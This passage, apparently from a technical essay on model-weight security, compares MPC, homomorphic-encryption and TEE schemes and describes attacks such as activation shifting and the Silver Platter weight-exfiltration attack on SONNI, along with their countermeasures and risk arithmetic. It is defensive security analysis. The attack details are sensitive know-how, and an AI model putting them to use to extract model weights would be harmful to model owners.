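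Lehmkuhl and colleagues built Muse in response. It puts a MAC on the client's shares, much as SPDZ does with every secret value. If the client adds 10, the MAC no longer matches and the server stops, so the client can learn only from the answers. Muse assumes that only the client cheats, which makes it 13 to 21 times as fast as earlier protocols that also protect against malicious clients.

Muse's online phase took about twice as long as that of a comparable semi-honest protocol, but that comparison leaves out most of the extra work. *SIMC 2.0* (2022), a later paper in the same line of research, puts Muse's computation and communication at at least 15 times those of Delphi, a similar semi-honest system. By then, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues had designed SIMC, a more efficient protocol for the same purpose.

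Muse covers image classifiers that use ReLU, and the trick with the 10 doesn't work as neatly on the smoother activation functions in many language models. But any protocol that lets a party shift activations unnoticed has the same underlying weakness. Researchers have been slow to address it in protocols for transformers. BOLT and BumbleBee assume semi-honest parties, and Yang and colleagues still did in 2026, citing earlier work that made the same assumption.

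If several hosts hold the shares, a client only sends a prompt and receives an answer, so it can't shift activations. The protocol between the hosts needs malicious security too, because they can still shift activations.

### When the host sends the weights as the answer

A host and a client can also work together without touching any activations. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an attack on a system that uses two-key homomorphic encryption. The owner encrypts the weights with one key, and the client encrypts its input with the other. A server computes the encrypted answer, which the client can read only if both the owner and the client help decrypt it.

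The server never holds a key, so it can't read the weights. But it can return some of the encrypted weights in place of the answer. The owner can't see what it is decrypting, so it helps decrypt them as usual, and the client receives weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The server and client can repeat it until they have the whole model, and every exchange looks normal to the owner.

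The owner would learn the client's secrets if it checked each answer before the client read it, so SONNI has the owner hide test inputs among the client's data instead. One ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots, and the owner puts test inputs into a few slots whose positions the server doesn't know. The owner helps the client read the answer only if the test results are correct. If the server has put weights into those slots, the results are wrong and the owner aborts.

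The chance of detecting a theft depends on how many weights the thieves take. With 1,024 slots, 32 of them for tests, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that an attempt to steal 10 weights at once goes unnoticed 72% of the time, and an attempt to steal 128 only 1.1% of the time. With two test slots, thieves who take one weight per query have a 1.5 × 10^−28 chance of getting all 32,768 weights of a model undetected, but they could take about 350 before the chance of detection reached one half. The owner therefore has to treat an abort as evidence of theft, not as a fault to fix with a restart.

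That model is a single matrix, about 30 million times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. If the service returns the plain product, a client could recover the matrix with honest queries, as in the example with W. The calculation shows that the check can stop this particular attack, but not that the method would work for a language model.

In SPDZ, an honest party opens only the values specified by the agreed program, and the MACs prevent the other parties from substituting weights for the answer. But a program that opens the weights is also a valid computation. If the hosts persuade the honest party to accept such a program as an update, the protocol will run it and reveal the weights. Every party should therefore refuse programs that the owner hasn't signed. The same precaution is necessary with a TEE, where the owner can enforce it by releasing the decryption key only to code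 it has approved.

### What the parties know about the design

In MPC protocols such as BOLT, the parties usually know the size of every matrix. This includes the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An owner who used a standard MPC protocol would have to tell every host the width before the first prompt.

The owner can disguise a matrix's size by padding it with rows and columns of zeros, for example from 8,192 by 8,192 to 10,000 by 10,000. Shares of zero look as random as any others, so the hosts can't tell where the real weights end. But the parties then have to store and multiply 49% more entries. Padding can hide exact sizes, but not whether the model has roughly 10 billion weights or a trillion.

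A TEE can hide the architecture better, because the owner can encrypt its description along with the weights. The host would still see how large the encrypted file is and how long each answer takes. Carlini and colleagues also cite a 2020 attack in which someone using the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all the model's hidden layers, so a TEE may not keep the architecture secret.

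### Copies outside the protocol

MPC protects only the copy of the weights that the parties hold. The owner has other copies on the machines where it trained the model, in backups, and wherever its staff test the model or prepare the next version. If the owner trained the model on the same company's cloud, the host had access to the weights before the owner split them.

These copies limit what better protection at the hosts can achieve. Suppose the weights have a 5% chance of being stolen from the owner's own machines and a 10% chance of being stolen from a single ordinary host. The total risk is 14.5%. Splitting the weights among three independent hosts, each with the same 10% risk, would reduce the risk from the hosts to 0.1% and the total to 5.1%. Adding more hosts would make almost no difference, but halving the risk at the owner's machines would reduce the total to 2.6%.

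Splitting the weights is also risky, because one machine has to hold all of them while it generates the random shares and sends them out. If an intruder controls that machine, the shares protect nothing. A faulty random number generator could be just as damaging. In the earlier example, the weight 7 had the shares 40, 93 and 76. If the third host could predict the 40 and the 93, it could add its own 76 and recover the weight. The owner also has to delete its copies of the shares and any seeds that generated them, because a forgotten folder with all three sets is another copy of the model. The owner has to repeat this process for every new version.

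A TEE has the same weakness at this stage. The owner must encrypt the weights on a machine it trusts, with an unpredictable key, and then guard that key. The key is easier to protect than terabytes of shares because it is short enough to keep in a tamperproof device, but anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model.
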